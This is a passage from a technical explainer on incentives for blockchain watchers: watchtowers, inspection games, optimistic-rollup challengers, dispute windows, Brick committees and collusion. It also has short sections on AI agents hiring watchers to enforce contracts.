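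The tower can ask for its deposit back, but then has to wait longer than the normal delay. During that time, Bob can still take the deposit if the tower missed a breach, so he has to check the blockchain occasionally, though much less often than without a tower. OrfeasLitos has published code for these transactions in *cerberus-script*.

*Counter-Collusion Smart Contracts for Watchtowers in Payment Channel Networks*, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, requires the tower's deposit to be larger than everything in the channel. For Alice and Bob's channel of 10, the deposit is slightly more than 10. If Alice publishes the state that gives her 7 and the tower misses it, Bob receives his 3 plus the deposit, or just over 13. He would have had 6 after an honest closing and 10 if the tower had done its job. Bob therefore does best when the tower fails, and he and Alice could profit together by knocking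 it offline. Zhang and colleagues assume that this won't happen, because a tower with a deposit at risk will pay for protection against such attacks.

### The cost of idle money

To cover the five channels of 60 each, a Cerberus tower would have to lock up more than 300, instead of the 100 the Pisa tower used. If that money could earn 5% a year elsewhere, the tower would need to charge each client at least 3 a year to protect 60, before paying for any equipment.

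Avarikioti had doubts about deposits before Cerberus. In a 2018 talk on joint work, *Incentivizing payment channel watchtowers*, she said that deposits would probably work but that she disliked them because only wealthy people could then run a tower. IMDEA Software (2022), a research institute in Madrid, says that having to lock up money for each user has held back the use of watchtowers. The institute had a reason to stress this problem, since it was announcing a rival design without watchtowers. But Leinweber and colleagues also think it unrealistic to expect anyone to put up deposits as high as Pisa requires.

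Lightning Labs describes its watchtowers as "altruistic", meaning that they receive nothing for stopping a breach, although an operator may charge for the service without guaranteeing success. People who want a tower typically run their own on a separate machine. They then don't have to trust a stranger, but both machines may still fail together if they share a power supply or their owner forgets to update them.

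Under the draft standard, the tower gives Bob a receipt but doesn't put down a deposit. The tower signs the data it received along with Bob's signature on that data, so it can't later claim that he sent something else. If Alice's old state then appears and the tower does nothing, anyone can use the state's identifier to decrypt the file in the receipt and check whether it contained a working penalty. The draft calls this "reputational accountability", since the tower risks only its reputation. The watchtower plugin for Core Lightning already has a command for retrieving such receipts.

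Bitcoin Optech (2023) reports that Sergi Delgado Segura, a watchtower developer, has identified two practical problems with receipts. Bob has to store another signature for every update, and the tower may have to keep its data forever in case someone accuses it. He suggested replacing the separate signatures with a cryptographic accumulator, a compact value used to prove whether an item belongs to a large set. Some accumulators allow deletion, so a tower could drop data when a client's subscription ends.

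### Checking a watcher when nothing happens

A receipt lets Bob prove a failure only after a breach has cost him money. He would prefer to know earlier if the tower has stopped working.

Under the contract that Zhang and colleagues propose, the tower must produce the latest state at the end of the job, even if nobody has cheated, or lose its fee and deposit to the client. Producing the state proves that the tower kept the data, but a tower could do this without checking any blocks.

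TEE Guard comes closer to proving that the tower was watching. It runs the watching program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed part of the processor that stops the machine's owner from altering the program and lets outsiders verify which program is running. Bob places copies of the program with several providers, and the copies contact one another after each new block and log the messages they receive. A gap in the logs shows which tower was offline, and a provider could hide its outage only by changing the logs on its competitors' machines.

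No provider puts down a deposit. Bob relies instead on at least one of them being honest and online. Leinweber and colleagues simulated towers that were each offline 35% of the time, and found that three towers together caught more than 96% of breaches. That is about the rate expected if the towers fail independently, as the simulation assumes. A flaw in a processor that all three use would break that assumption. Someone who extracted Bob's secrets could send the penalty money to themselves, but only if an old state had appeared on the blockchain. In the worst case, a provider working with Alice could take all the money in the channel.

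The service would be cheap. Leinweber and colleagues estimated that, at 2019 cloud prices, a machine that could watch 45,000 channels would cost about $80 a month, or 0.18 cents per channel. If it watched only 5,000 channels, the cost would be 1.6 cents per channel. These figures don't include the cost of finding providers that Bob has good reason to think won't collude.

### Hiring a watcher for an agreement between AI agents

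An AI agent that hires a watcher needs to give it a duty whose neglect can be proved, obtain a signed record that the watcher accepted, and make sure the watcher has something to lose. Take the exclusive dataset licence that agent A sold to agent B, with collateral locked for 1,000 blocks. B could instruct a watcher to check a particular public registry until block 900 and, if it shows a second licence signed by A for the same dataset, to submit both licences before block 1,000. This is better than asking the watcher to "make sure A keeps its promise", because no smart contract could verify whether the watcher had done that.

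The watcher would sign this instruction together with B's signature and lock a deposit that the contract reserves for B alone. The watcher would not need access to B's accounts, because A's signatures are all the evidence the contract requires. If B returned and found two licences in the registry and no report from the watcher, B could prove the watcher's failure the same way a Pisa client would.

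This arrangement depends on the second licence appearing in the registry. Alice has to publish her old state to profit from it, so a breach of a payment channel always leaves public evidence. But if agent A sold the dataset secretly, B could prove neither A's breach nor the watcher's failure. B could insist that licences are valid only if they are registered. That would deter buyers who need a valid licence from buying secretly, but not those who only want the data.

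## Why anyone would keep watching when breaches are rare

Even when a breach leaves public evidence, someone has to keep looking for it, and looking costs money. *Towards Secure and Efficient Payment Channels* (Avarikioti, Laufenberg and colleagues, 2018) proposes that cheaters pay for this. Each party to a channel sets some money aside at the start. If one of them publishes a revoked state, the watchtowers that passed along the winning proof share that party's reserve, but they get nothing if nobody cheats.

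This kind of payment leads to a puzzle:

1. Watching costs something every day, whether or not anyone cheats.
2. If someone is always watching and the penalty is large enough, nobody cheats.
3. If nobody cheats, a watcher who earns money only from catches earns nothing.
4. A watcher with costs and no income stops watching.
5. Once nobody is watching, cheating pays again.

A post on an Ethereum research forum, *Great post from Ed Felten on why verifiers are hard*, sums up the computer scientist's argument in one line: "If cops are paid per crime solved, there will be no police." This is slightly overstated, because the return of cheating in step 5 would bring some watchers back. Avarikioti and colleagues prove that towers do best by following their protocol, but they calculate only what a tower can expect once someone has cheated. They leave out the cost of watching and the chance that nobody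 ever cheats.

Bob has a better reason than a hired watcher to watch his channel, because he loses his own money if he misses a breach. A hired watcher doesn't risk its own money unless the contract requires it to, as Pisa and Cerberus do with deposits.

### The inspection game

Game theorists call this situation an inspection game. In each round, watching costs the watcher *c*, and catching a breach pays *R*. Alice gains *G* from a breach if nobody is watching and loses *L* if someone is. Take *c* = 1 and *R* = 100, with *G* = 3 and *L* = 4 as in the payment channel. Each cell lists the watcher's payoff first, then Alice's.

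| | Alice breaches | Alice keeps her promise |
|---|---|---|
| The watcher watches | 99, −4 | −1, 0 |
| The watcher does not | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the watcher watches, Alice keeps her promise. The watcher then saves money by stopping, Alice responds by cheating, and watching becomes worthwhile again. The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which each chooses at random, with probabilities that make the other's two options equally good on average.

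Call the probability of a breach *x*. Watching earns *xR* − *c* on average and not watching earns 0, so the watcher is indifferent when

*x* = *c*/*R* = 1%.

Call the probability of watching *y*. As in the payment channel, Alice is indifferent when

*y* = *G*/(*G* + *L*) = 3/7, or about 43%.

Alice therefore cheats in one round out of a hundred, and the watcher misses four out of seven breaches, so about 0.57% of all rounds end in a successful theft.

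### What a heavier penalty does

Suppose the penalty *L* rises from 4 to 40 while the reward for a catch, *R*, stays at 100. The breach rate is *c*/*R*, which doesn't depend on *L*, so it stays at 1%. But the watching rate drops from 43% to 3/43, or 7%, so successful thefts rise to 0.93% of rounds.

The heavier penalty deters Alice at first. But with fewer breaches to catch, the watcher has less reason to watch and watches less, until cheating is as attractive as before. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) traces this point to Tsebelis, who used speeding as an example. A driver who considers only the probability of being caught forgets that the police choose that probability and adjust it to how people drive.

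Ishikawa and Fontanari argue that penalties work after all when populations are finite. They simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors who copy more successful peers. Crime almost always died out when penalties were very heavy or barely larger than the gain from crime, and it survived most often when penalties were in between. The result depends on two features of the model. First, people can copy only strategies that someone still uses, so crime can never return once the last criminal has reformed, whereas a real trader can think of cheating at any time. Second, when the penalty is large, inspectors change their behaviour very slowly while punished criminals reform almost at once, so inspectors keep inspecting long after it has stopped benefiting them.

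A simpler way to make larger penalties reduce breaches is to pay the watcher out of the cheater's deposit. If the watcher receives all of it, *R* equals *L*, and the breach rate becomes *c*/*L*.

| Penalty | Watching | Breaches if the reward is always 100 | Breaches if the reward is the penalty | Successful thefts if the reward is the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 43% | 1% | 25% | 14% |
| 40 | 7% | 1% | 2.5% | 2.3% |
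| 400 | 0.7% | 1% | 0.25% | 0.25% |

A larger deposit now reduces both breaches and thefts by making watching more lucrative, yet it still leads to less watching. *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (Mamageishvili and Felten, 2023) reaches the same conclusion about deposits and watching. In its model, the watcher also loses money by missing a breach, and this loss adds as much to the incentive to watch as an equal reward. If a watcher in the example earned 100 for a catch and forfeited 100 for a miss, the breach rate would halve to 0.5%.

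### Optimistic rollups and the verifier's dilemma

Optimistic rollups are the largest systems that depend on voluntary watching. A rollup processes transactions away from the main blockchain to make them cheaper. Users deposit money in a smart contract, and an operator called the proposer carries out their transactions and regularly posts a short summary of the resulting balances. Repeating the work on the main blockchain would be too expensive, so the contract accepts each summary by default when a dispute window closes, usually after a week. If a challenger contests a summary before then and it proves false, the contract rejects it and takes the proposer's own deposit.

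One honest challenger is enough to protect everyone, but that challenger has to rerun every transaction to check the summaries. *One Node, Two Roles* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a suitable computer costs about a dollar an hour for Arbitrum, one of the two largest optimistic rollups. Posting or contesting a summary also requires a stake of about $9.8 million, which could earn $56 an hour elsewhere at 5% a year. As long as every summary is correct, nobody reimburses the challenger for these costs.

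This problem is called the verifier's dilemma, a name that goes back to a 2015 paper by Loi Luu, Jason Teutsch and two colleagues. According to Truebit, the company Teutsch founded, the paper argued that computers in a blockchain network may have no incentive to verify blocks that others created. Designers still sometimes leave out the cost of checking. *Calyx* (Apel, Avarikioti and colleagues, 2025) describes a rollup that hides who pays whom. Its formula for the operator's deposit accounts for the cost of submitting a proof of fraud, but not the cost of inspecting all the batches that turn out to be fine.

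Adding challengers doesn't solve the problem, because each can leave the work to the others. Liu and Zeng (2024) studied two challengers in *Games in Public Announcement*. They found that if the reward for catching a breach is large enough compared with the loss from missing one, there is an equilibrium in which one challenger checks as often as it would alone and the other never checks.

Mamageishvili and Felten let any number of watchers share the reward and assume that all of them behave alike. The chance that at least one is checking then doesn't depend on how many there are, because it has to leave the proposer indifferent between honesty and fraud, and that depends only on what the proposer stands to gain or lose. With the figures from the inspection game, 20 watchers would together provide the same 43% coverage as one, and each would watch less than 3% of the time. Breaches would rise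 from 1% to about 1.3%, because watching for a share of the reward is only worthwhile if breaches are more frequent.

The effect is larger in Mamageishvili and Felten's own example, a rollup holding $1 billion with a proposer's deposit of $1 million. About one claim in 1.1 million is false with one challenger, compared with one in 190,000 with twelve. They recommend having as few challengers as possible, plus some spares in case of outages.

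### Testing the watchers at random

Another solution is to pay watchers for watching itself, which requires a way to check that they are doing it. Mamageishvili and Felten point out that a system's designer could post false claims on purpose. In the inspection game, planting breaches in just over 1% of rounds would make constant watching worthwhile. With a reward of 100 per catch, the designer would pay about 1 per round, roughly what watching costs.

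They also propose requiring challengers to post their results in randomly chosen rounds. Whether a challenger has to post depends on the result, so nobody can find out without doing the computation. The reward can be large and infrequent, but here too it has to cover the cost of checking on average.

*Looking for Attention* (Lee, 2025) turns the idea into a detailed protocol called the Randomized Attention Test. It relies on a rollup's summary normally being the top hash of a Merkle tree, in which each hash is calculated from the two below it. The rollup's registered challengers, called validators, have put down deposits.

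1. The proposer posts the top hash as usual.
2. The contract uses that hash and recent blockchain data to decide whether to hold a test and, if so, which validator to test.
3. The validator has a limited time to submit the two hashes directly below the top one. A validator who has rerun the transactions already knows them.
4. The contract combines the two hashes and compares the result with the top hash. If they match, the validator passes. A validator who submits nothing pays a penalty. If the hashes don't match, either the proposer or the validator has the wrong balances, and the contract opens a dispute.

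An idle validator saves the cost of checking but risks the penalty. With *N* validators, everyone stays attentive and the proposer stays honest if

*cost of checking* ≤ *probability of a test* × *penalty* / *N*.

Lee assumes a cost of $600 a month, or about 14 cents for each ten-minute period between summaries. With 10 validators and a penalty of $498, a test in 0.28% of periods is enough, or one every two and a half days. Each validator would then face a test about every 25 days. (Lee gives 75 days, which would fit a cost of $200 a month.) Lee concludes that penalties under $1,000 and tests in under 1% of periods can be enough.

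However, under the formula, the necessary test frequency grows in proportion to the number of validators, so penalties and tests within those limits can keep at most about 70 validators attentive. A thousand validators facing a $500 penalty would need a test in 28% of periods.

Lee's model assumes that all validators have the same costs, that an attentive validator always notices fraud and wins the dispute, and that nobody can keep a response off the main blockchain. Under these assumptions, the result holds even if a proposer can avoid triggering a test when posting a false summary, because the tests on honest summaries keep validators attentive. Lee acknowledges that passing a test doesn't prove that a validator could complete a dispute, and mentions a faulty configuration at the rollup Kroma in 2024.

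The design has two further gaps. The penalty discourages registered validators from slacking but gives nobody a reason to register. A validator who is free to leave will stay only if the regular fee covers the $600. A lazy validator could also ask another computer for the two hashes, and a dishonest proposer would willingly supply them because it knows which two produce its false summary.

Agent B could similarly test the watcher it hired for its dataset licence by asking at random times for a hash of the registry's latest entries. A correct answer would show that the watcher had access to the registry that day, but not that it had compared the licences. Agent B could also test the comparison by planting a duplicate licence in a test registry.

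### Paying for checks or for names

One watcher can also collect a reward for attention several times. Anchuri and colleagues at Offchain Labs, which develops Arbitrum, examine this problem in TRACE, a scheme that pays participants for proving they hold the intermediate results of the rollup's computation. Someone who has done the computation once can register under several names and submit a proof for each.

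On Arbitrum, running a computer costs about $1.00 an hour, and producing the proofs for one name costs another $0.91. A newcomer has to pay both, while an existing operator can add a name for $0.91. If the total reward doesn't shrink as more names register, the largest number of independent operators who would each be content with one name is

1 + 2 × 0.91/1.00 = 2.8,

which in practice means two. Longer proofs would raise the limit to 29, but only by making every name expensive to maintain.

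The alternative is a reward pool that shrinks when too many names claim from it. Such a pool could support 30 separate operators at the original cost, but it could equally well support 15 operators with two names each. A count of 30 names therefore wouldn't show how many operators had checked anything.

### Splitting the reward for a catch

The contract must specify who gets paid when a challenger catches a false claim. *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (Lee, Nguyen and Lee, 2025) sets two goals for these payments. An honest challenger who responds to a false claim should not expect to lose money. A dishonest proposer and any challengers secretly working for it should together lose at least a fixed share of the deposit.

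In their model, the contract pays part of the deposit to successful challengers and destroys the rest. Many rollups reward only one winner, so the order in which challenges go through decides everything. Lee and colleagues consider three ways of setting that order:

- **The proposer sells priority.** Its secret partners can outbid everyone, because the money they pay returns to their own side. Honest challengers never win and lose what they spent on checking.
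- **The operators who assemble blocks sell priority.** Challengers have already paid for checking when the bidding starts, so they will bid up to the full value of the prize. The winner has nothing left to cover the cost of checking.
- **The order is random.** Each of *N* challengers wins with probability 1/*N*, so the reward has to be at least *N* times the cost of checking, plus the winner's cost of pursuing the dispute.

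Paying every successful challenger an equal share removes the reason to buy a place in the queue. Let *D* be the deposit, *c* each challenger's total cost, *φ* the share of challengers who collude with the proposer, and *η* the share of the deposit that the colluding group must lose. The share of the deposit paid out, *α*, then has to satisfy

*Nc*/*D* ≤ *α* ≤ (1 − *η*)/*φ*,

and it can't exceed 1. The lower limit lets honest challengers break even. The upper limit stops the colluders from recovering too much of the deposit through their own challenges.

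Suppose there are 20 challengers with costs of 50 each, and the deposit is 10,000. Eight of the challengers, a share of 0.4, collude with the depositor, and their side must lose at least 0.8 of the deposit. The contract must pay challengers at least 20 × 50/10,000 = 0.1 of the deposit to cover their costs, and at most 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 to keep the colluding side's loss high enough. If it pays out 0.3, each challenger receives 150. The eight colluders recover 1,200, so their side loses 8,800, or 88% of the deposit.

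Lee and colleagues call this arrangement "scale-free", meaning that honest challengers can join without requiring a larger deposit. The example supports this only within a narrow range. If the colluding share stays at 0.4, the lower limit reaches 0.5 at 100 challengers, and with 101 no value of *α* works. If the number of colluders stays at eight instead, both limits rise, but the upper one stops at 1, which it reaches at 40 challengers. The lower limit keeps rising, and beyond 200 challengers even the whole deposit can't cover everyone's costs, so a system could outgrow its deposit by attracting too many honest challengers. Lee and colleagues do note that the property holds only while the colluding share is above 1 − *η*, which is 20% here.

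Picking one winner at random is cheaper on this measure, because only the winner needs compensation for pursuing the dispute. If checking costs each of 20 challengers 30 and a dispute costs 20, a single random prize must be at least 620, compared with 1,000 for paying all 20. The advantage of having many winners is that nobody can profit by buying priority.

Both goals also apply only after a false claim has appeared, so they don't cover the months of checking in which nothing was wrong. Suppose one claim in a hundred is false. Each challenger then spends 3,000 on checking for every 20 spent on a dispute, so repaying 20 challengers would take 60,400, and the deposit is only 10,000. The reward for a catch can make it worthwhile to report a fraud already noticed, but some other payment has to fund the search.

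### A proposer that challenges itself

The proposer can also register as a challenger under another name. In *Hollow Victory* (Lee, 2025), a proposer posts a false summary and waits to see whether anyone objects. If an honest challenger does, the proposer opens a second dispute through its challenger account and lets that one finish first, so the proposer collects the reward for catching its own fraud.

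If the contract pays out a share *α* of the deposit *D*, the proposer loses only (1 − *α*) × *D*, apart from fees. With a payout of 100%, it loses almost nothing. The contract still rejects the false summary, so users keep their money. But the honest challenger has paid for the checking and the dispute and receives nothing, while the proposer can afford to try again. Lee reports that most rollups guarantee challengers all or nearly all of the deposit. Arbitrum guarantees only 1%, though its governing body can award more.

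A proposer without a second account could auction off the right to win the dispute. Challengers would bid nearly the whole reward, since losing the auction leaves them with nothing, and the proposer would keep the winner's payment. In Lee's model, more bidders and higher rewards both reduce the proposer's loss. But the auction might not attract many bidders. If 19 challengers value the prize at amounts within 100 of one another, the winner can expect to gain only 5. Each challenger has a one in 19 chance of winning, so taking part is worth about 0.26 to each of them before any costs.

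Lee suggests holding the reward in escrow until every dispute about a summary is over, so that finishing first gives no advantage. Even with escrow, someone who sees an honest challenge coming can still submit one alongside it. Alternatively, challengers could submit a hash of their decision and reveal it later, which prevents the proposer from waiting for an honest challenge and copying it but adds transactions.

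If the contract destroys half of the 10,000 deposit, a proposer who wins the reward with another of its accounts still loses 5,000, no matter how many accounts it controls. Pisa destroys a failed tower's deposit for a similar reason. The drawback is that honest challengers have only the remaining 5,000 to share.

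## Time limits and the need to be online

Rewards and random tests can keep someone watching, but the watcher must also respond to a breach in time. A penalty with a dispute window works only if an honest party or its watcher sees the breach, and the blockchain accepts the response, before the window closes. The newer channels of Lerner and Futoransky have the same requirement.

Computer scientists distinguish safety, which means that bad things such as theft never happen, from liveness, which means that good things such as the network accepting a transaction eventually do. An ordinary outage harms only liveness. If Bob can't get a payment onto the blockchain today, he notices and sends it again tomorrow. Avarikioti and colleagues point out that the same outage during a dispute can cost him his money, because his silence counts as agreement once the dispute window closes. The length of the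 window is also public, so an attacker knows how long an outage has to last.

### Offline at the wrong time

With Lightning's usual window of 144 blocks, Bob or his tower has to check the blockchain about once a day for as long as the channel is open. If he misses 1% of days at random, he has a 26% chance of missing at least one in a month. He loses money only if Alice cheats on a day he misses, and she may not know when he is offline unless she caused the outage by flooding his connection with traffic.

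A tower can suffer the same attack. Under Pisa, a tower that did its job may still lose its deposit if someone delays its answer past the deadline. In *Payout Races and Congested Channels*, Weintraub, Nita-Rotaru and colleagues (2024) found a separate flaw in how Lightning handles payments in progress, and criticised the available defences for relying partly on "unrealistic uptime expectations".

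### An old view of the blockchain

Bob can also miss the window while he is online and watching. His computer learns of new blocks from a handful of other computers. If an attacker controls all of them, the attacker can delay the blocks by hours or days, and the window may have closed by the time Bob sees Alice's old state.

*Time-Dilation Attacks on the Lightning Network* (Riard, 2020) reports simulations of how long a node must be isolated before it falls 144 blocks behind. A full node, which checks the whole blockchain itself, fell that far behind after 36 hours, and a light client, which many phone wallets use, after 24. The paper's headline figure of two hours applies to payments in transit through a channel, which have much shorter deadlines than those for contesting revoked states.

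Once the attacker had isolated a full node, the attack worked about 93% of the time. Isolating a full node is difficult, but in early 2020 it was easy to isolate one common type of light client. Only about 50 honest servers supported these clients, and each client chose eight servers at random. An attacker running 500 more servers could have isolated 47% of new installations.

Bob would struggle to recognise the attack, because blocks arrive irregularly even when nothing is wrong. Gaps of more than 30 minutes occur about seven times a day, so a sensitive alarm would often go off when there was no attack. Even a correct alarm wouldn't help if his penalty transaction had to travel through the attacker's computers. A watchtower with its own connection helps with both problems.

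### Too many disputes at once

Blocks have limited room, and people compete for it by offering fees. If many disputes begin at the same time, some answers may not get into a block before their deadlines.

*Flood & Loot* (Harris, 2020) describes an attacker who leaves payments unresolved in many channels, so that the victims must all claim their money on the blockchain at once. Attacking 85 channels was enough to guarantee some theft, even if the victims' transactions filled entire blocks. Finding victims would have been easy, since 95% of the nodes that responded to a request agreed to open a channel with a stranger. The attacker never uses a revoked state, so no penalty applies, and the attacker loses only fees if the attempt fails.

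Publishing revoked states can cause the same congestion. *Mass Exit Attacks on the Lightning Network* (Sguanci and Sidiropoulos, 2022) used a map of the network from May 2022, with 17,813 nodes and 84,927 channels, and found 30 nodes that together were party to 23.7% of all channels. It then simulated a group of 30 nodes publishing old states in all their channels at once, during a repeat of the Bitcoin congestion of December 2017. The group could expect a profit of more than 750 bitcoin, even if the victims' software raised its fee offers every seven blocks.

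The model assumes that the attackers rightfully own half of the money in each channel on average, so they profit if they win more than half of the disputed money. The channels of the 30 nodes chosen for this attack held 1,685 bitcoin, so the attackers would have to win about 94% of it to make a profit of 750 bitcoin. In the ordinary traffic of January 2022, by contrast, even a short window was generally enough to protect the victims. The simulation leaves out the attackers' fees. Most of the 30 nodes also appeared to be exchanges, wallet providers and similar businesses, which would lose their customers if they attacked. Sguanci and Sidiropoulos present the result as a warning about centralisation, not an immediate threat.

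Still, it exposes a weakness that calculations for a single channel miss. The penalty may be large enough to deter Alice if she cheats alone, but each additional person who cheats at the same time makes her less likely to be penalized, because all the victims need the same block space.

Congestion has also made people miss deadlines outside payment channels, without anyone planning it. On 12 March 2020, the price of ether, Ethereum's currency, fell by more than half in less than a day, and panic selling congested the blockchain. The fall also triggered auctions at MakerDAO, a lending system that sells borrowers' collateral when its value falls too far. Many bidders couldn't get their bids accepted before the auctions ended, so the collateral sold for almost nothing. *Sliding Window Challenge Process for Congestion Detection* (Lotem, Azouvi and colleagues, 2022) reports that one user allegedly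 gained $8.3 million worth of ether this way.

### Watchers that fail together

Bob might hire three watchers instead of one. Suppose each has a probability of 0.02 of being down for an entire dispute window. If they fail independently, the chance that all three are down is

0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.000008,

or one in 125,000. Now add a probability of 0.005 that something stops all of them at once, such as a failure at a cloud provider they share. The chance that nobody answers rises to about 0.005, or one in 200, which is more than 600 times as high. Hiring a fourth watcher with the same provider would barely change it.

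Whether a shared cause of failure matters depends on the penalty. In the earlier example of an eltoo channel, where a cheater loses only a small fee, deterrence required a detection rate of 99.97%. Three independent watchers exceed that rate, but with the shared cause of failure they reach only 99.5%. Deterrence is even weaker if Alice can see the failure happening. A large cloud outage is public knowledge, so she could wait for one and publish her old state then, when the chance of detection is close to zero even if the average is high.

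AI agents may be especially prone to shared failures, though this is an inference from the arithmetic and these studies did not test it. Three watching agents hired from different firms might all run on the same company's model, and an outage at that company would stop all three. They might also make the same mistakes. If agent A sold its dataset a second time under an oddly worded licence, all three could fail to recognise the sale as a duplicate. Agent B should therefore ask its watchers which model, cloud and source of blockchain data they use, as well as who owns them.

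Agents that share a model could also cause congestion. If thousands of trading agents run on one model and react to the same news by closing their agreements, their disputes will reach the blockchain at the same time.

### How long the window should be

A longer window gives Bob more time to come back online, notice that his view is out of date or wait for congestion to pass. It also makes Alice wait longer for her money when she closes honestly and he doesn't respond. The table below uses three default windows that Riard found in Lightning software in 2020, and assumes that Alice has 7 in the channel and could earn 5% a year on it elsewhere.

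| Window | Approximate time | Isolation needed to defeat it (full node) | Interest Alice loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 144 blocks | 1 day | 36 hours | 0.001 |
| 720 blocks | 5 days | 182 hours | 0.005 |
| 2,016 blocks | 2 weeks | 508 hours | 0.013 |

Bob can make Alice wait for her money by not answering. People call this kind of harassment griefing. The lost interest looks trivial next to the 3 that Bob could lose to an old state, but Alice may need the money this week. Longer windows make griefing worse, and so do payments that pass through several channels, because each channel on the route needs its own safety margin. With five intermediaries and a margin of 40 blocks each, an unfinished payment can tie up money in the first channel for more than 200 blocks, or about 33 hours.

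LND, the Lightning Labs program, sets a longer window for larger channels. Sguanci and Sidiropoulos put the default at about 539 blocks for a channel of average size in May 2022. Scaling the window this way seems sensible, since a large channel is worth more effort to attack, but it doesn't protect against extreme congestion. In the simulation based on December 2017, many channels lost money even with a window of 1,000 blocks if the victims never raised their fees.

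Lotem and colleagues propose a short window that lengthens when the blockchain is congested. A block counts as congested if transactions paying more than a certain fee take up more than a certain share of it. The window closes only after *N* consecutive blocks of which at least *K* were uncongested, or when it reaches a fixed maximum length.

Miners could try to cheat by making their own blocks look busier or emptier than they should. For Ethereum, which still relied on miners at the time, Lotem and colleagues calculated that a three-hour window would withstand more than 99% of attacks by miners with up to 33% of the network's computing power. A one-hour window would do about as well against miners with up to 27%. They acknowledge that their model treats each block's congestion as independent of its neighbours', whereas real congestion tends to last for many blocks. The extension does not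 help Bob if he is offline or looking at an old view of an uncongested blockchain.

### Fixing the date in advance

In Lightning, Alice decides when the window opens, so Bob has to be ready every day. *Sleepy Channels* (Aumayr, Thyagarajan and colleagues, 2021) gives each channel an end date instead. If Alice closes the channel early by herself, her share stays locked until that date unless Bob releases it. Bob can be away for weeks and still punish her for using an old state, as long as he is online shortly before the end date.

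An honest Alice could therefore wait a long time for her money. To discourage this, both parties put extra collateral into the channel, and each gets it back much sooner by being online to respond. They can put in less if they trust each other. The design works on Bitcoin as it is and needs no watchtower.

In *Poster*, a conference summary of the sleepy channel design, Aumayr, Thyagarajan and colleagues (2023) estimate that Lightning users are about 30 times as likely as sleepy channel users to have funds at risk over a month. The figure mostly reflects how many times each user has to check, which is 30 in Lightning and one in a sleepy channel. For someone who misses 1% of checks, the risk of missing at least one is 26% in Lightning and 1% in a sleepy channel.

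The drawback is that Alice also knows the date, so she can save her attack on Bob's connection for the one day he has to be online. If many channels ended on the same day, their owners could also have to compete for block space, so it would make sense to spread the dates out.

### Brick: closing without a deadline

Brick, the design by Avarikioti and colleagues, has no dispute window. Instead, a committee must approve any closing that only one party wants. Alice and Bob choose the committee's 3*f* + 1 members, called wardens, of whom up to *f* may be malicious. Important steps require 2*f* + 1 wardens. Avarikioti and colleagues recommend 13 wardens, so *f* is 4 and the threshold is 9.

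1. Alice and Bob sign a hash of each new state together with its number. They send the wardens only the signed number, so the wardens never see the balances.
2. Each warden checks both signatures, makes sure that the number is exactly one higher than the last, stores it and returns a signed receipt.
3. A party who has nine receipts can treat the new state as final.
4. If Alice stops responding and Bob wants to close the channel, he asks the wardens for help. Each warden publishes the latest number it has stored and stops accepting updates.
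5. Once nine wardens have published, Bob submits the state that matches the highest of their numbers, and the smart contract pays out accordingly.

If Alice and Bob agree on the closing, they don't need the wardens at all.

Suppose the latest state is number 100 and Alice wants to close the channel at number 50. At least nine wardens gave receipts for number 100, and at least nine must publish a number for her closing. There are only 13 wardens, so at least five must belong to both groups. At most four are malicious, which leaves at least one honest warden who publishes 100. For any *f*, the two groups share at least

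2 × (2*f* + 1) − (3*f* + 1) = *f* + 1

wardens, always one more than the number who may be malicious.

This argument doesn't depend on timing. The contract waits for nine answers, however long they take, and never counts Bob's silence as agreement. Alice can delay the closing by congesting the blockchain or cutting off some of the wardens, but she gains nothing from the old state by doing so. If five or more wardens disappear, neither party can close the channel alone until enough of them return. This locks up the money but doesn't let either party steal it.

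Any warden an attacker controls counts toward the limit of four malicious wardens. If five of the 13 ran on one company's servers, someone who broke into those servers could control all five, and the proof would no longer hold. Shared providers therefore matter when choosing wardens, as they do when choosing watchers.

### What Brick costs

Wardens might also misbehave for money, so each one locks collateral equal to the channel's value divided by *f*. In a channel worth 10, each of the 13 wardens locks 2.5. A warden who gave a receipt for number 100 and then publishes number 50 has signed two contradictory messages, and a party who submits both can claim that warden's collateral.

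To close at an old state, Alice needs false numbers from at least five wardens, even if another four are honest but haven't heard about the latest update. The five have 12.5 at stake between them, more than the whole channel is worth. Alice holds their receipts too, so she would earn more by exposing them than by using their false numbers. If she exposes five or more, she receives their collateral and the contract gives Bob the entire channel.

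The committee also needs more than seven members. With 13 members, the richer party has at least 5 in the channel, compared with 2.5 for each warden. That party therefore has more to lose than any warden if both parties abandon the channel to trap the wardens' money.

The collateral is expensive. The 13 wardens lock 32.5 to protect a channel worth 10, and the total is slightly more than three times the channel's value however large the committee is. At 5% a year, the idle money costs about 1.6, or 16% of the channel's value. A Cerberus tower would need to lock only about a third as much. The wardens also receive a small fee for every update, and the first nine to help with a one-sided closing share another fee.

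Brick is inexpensive to set up and adds little delay. At May 2020 prices, putting the contract on Ethereum cost about €9. On a test network where a message and its reply took 0.1 seconds, an update took 0.11 seconds with 7 wardens and 0.13 seconds with 151. However, Brick needs more capable smart contracts than Bitcoin offers. Bob can safely go offline for a month, but nine wardens still have to be online every time he and Alice update the channel.

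*Thunderdome* extends Brick to people who don't share a channel. Alice and Bob each have a Brick channel with an intermediary, Ingrid, and use money from both to pay each other directly. Ingrid takes part only when they open or close this arrangement. Since she doesn't see the payments in between, Alice and Bob could cheat her by giving the two committees different final states, one in which Alice owns everything and one in which Bob does. To prevent this, the contracts for the two channels compare the states they have received and both use the one with the higher number. If the numbers are the same but the states differ, both use the state from the contract that the parties chose in advance.

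With ten wardens in each committee, setting up and opening the underlying channel costs about $15, and the most expensive way of closing it costs about $7. These are 1.5 and 3 times the corresponding costs in Perun, a similar design that relies on deadlines. These figures cover only transaction fees, not what the wardens could have earned by investing their collateral elsewhere.

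## Bribery and collusion

Watchers can go offline by accident, but Alice could also pay them to stop watching. Bribery means paying one party not to act. Collusion is a joint plan among parties whose job is to check one another, such as three watchers who all agree not to watch.

Alice could try to bribe the watcher who would report her breach, or the enforcer who would carry out the penalty. On a blockchain, the enforcer is whoever assembles the blocks. Some agreements also use a mediator, who handles both sides' private information or decides whose move comes first.

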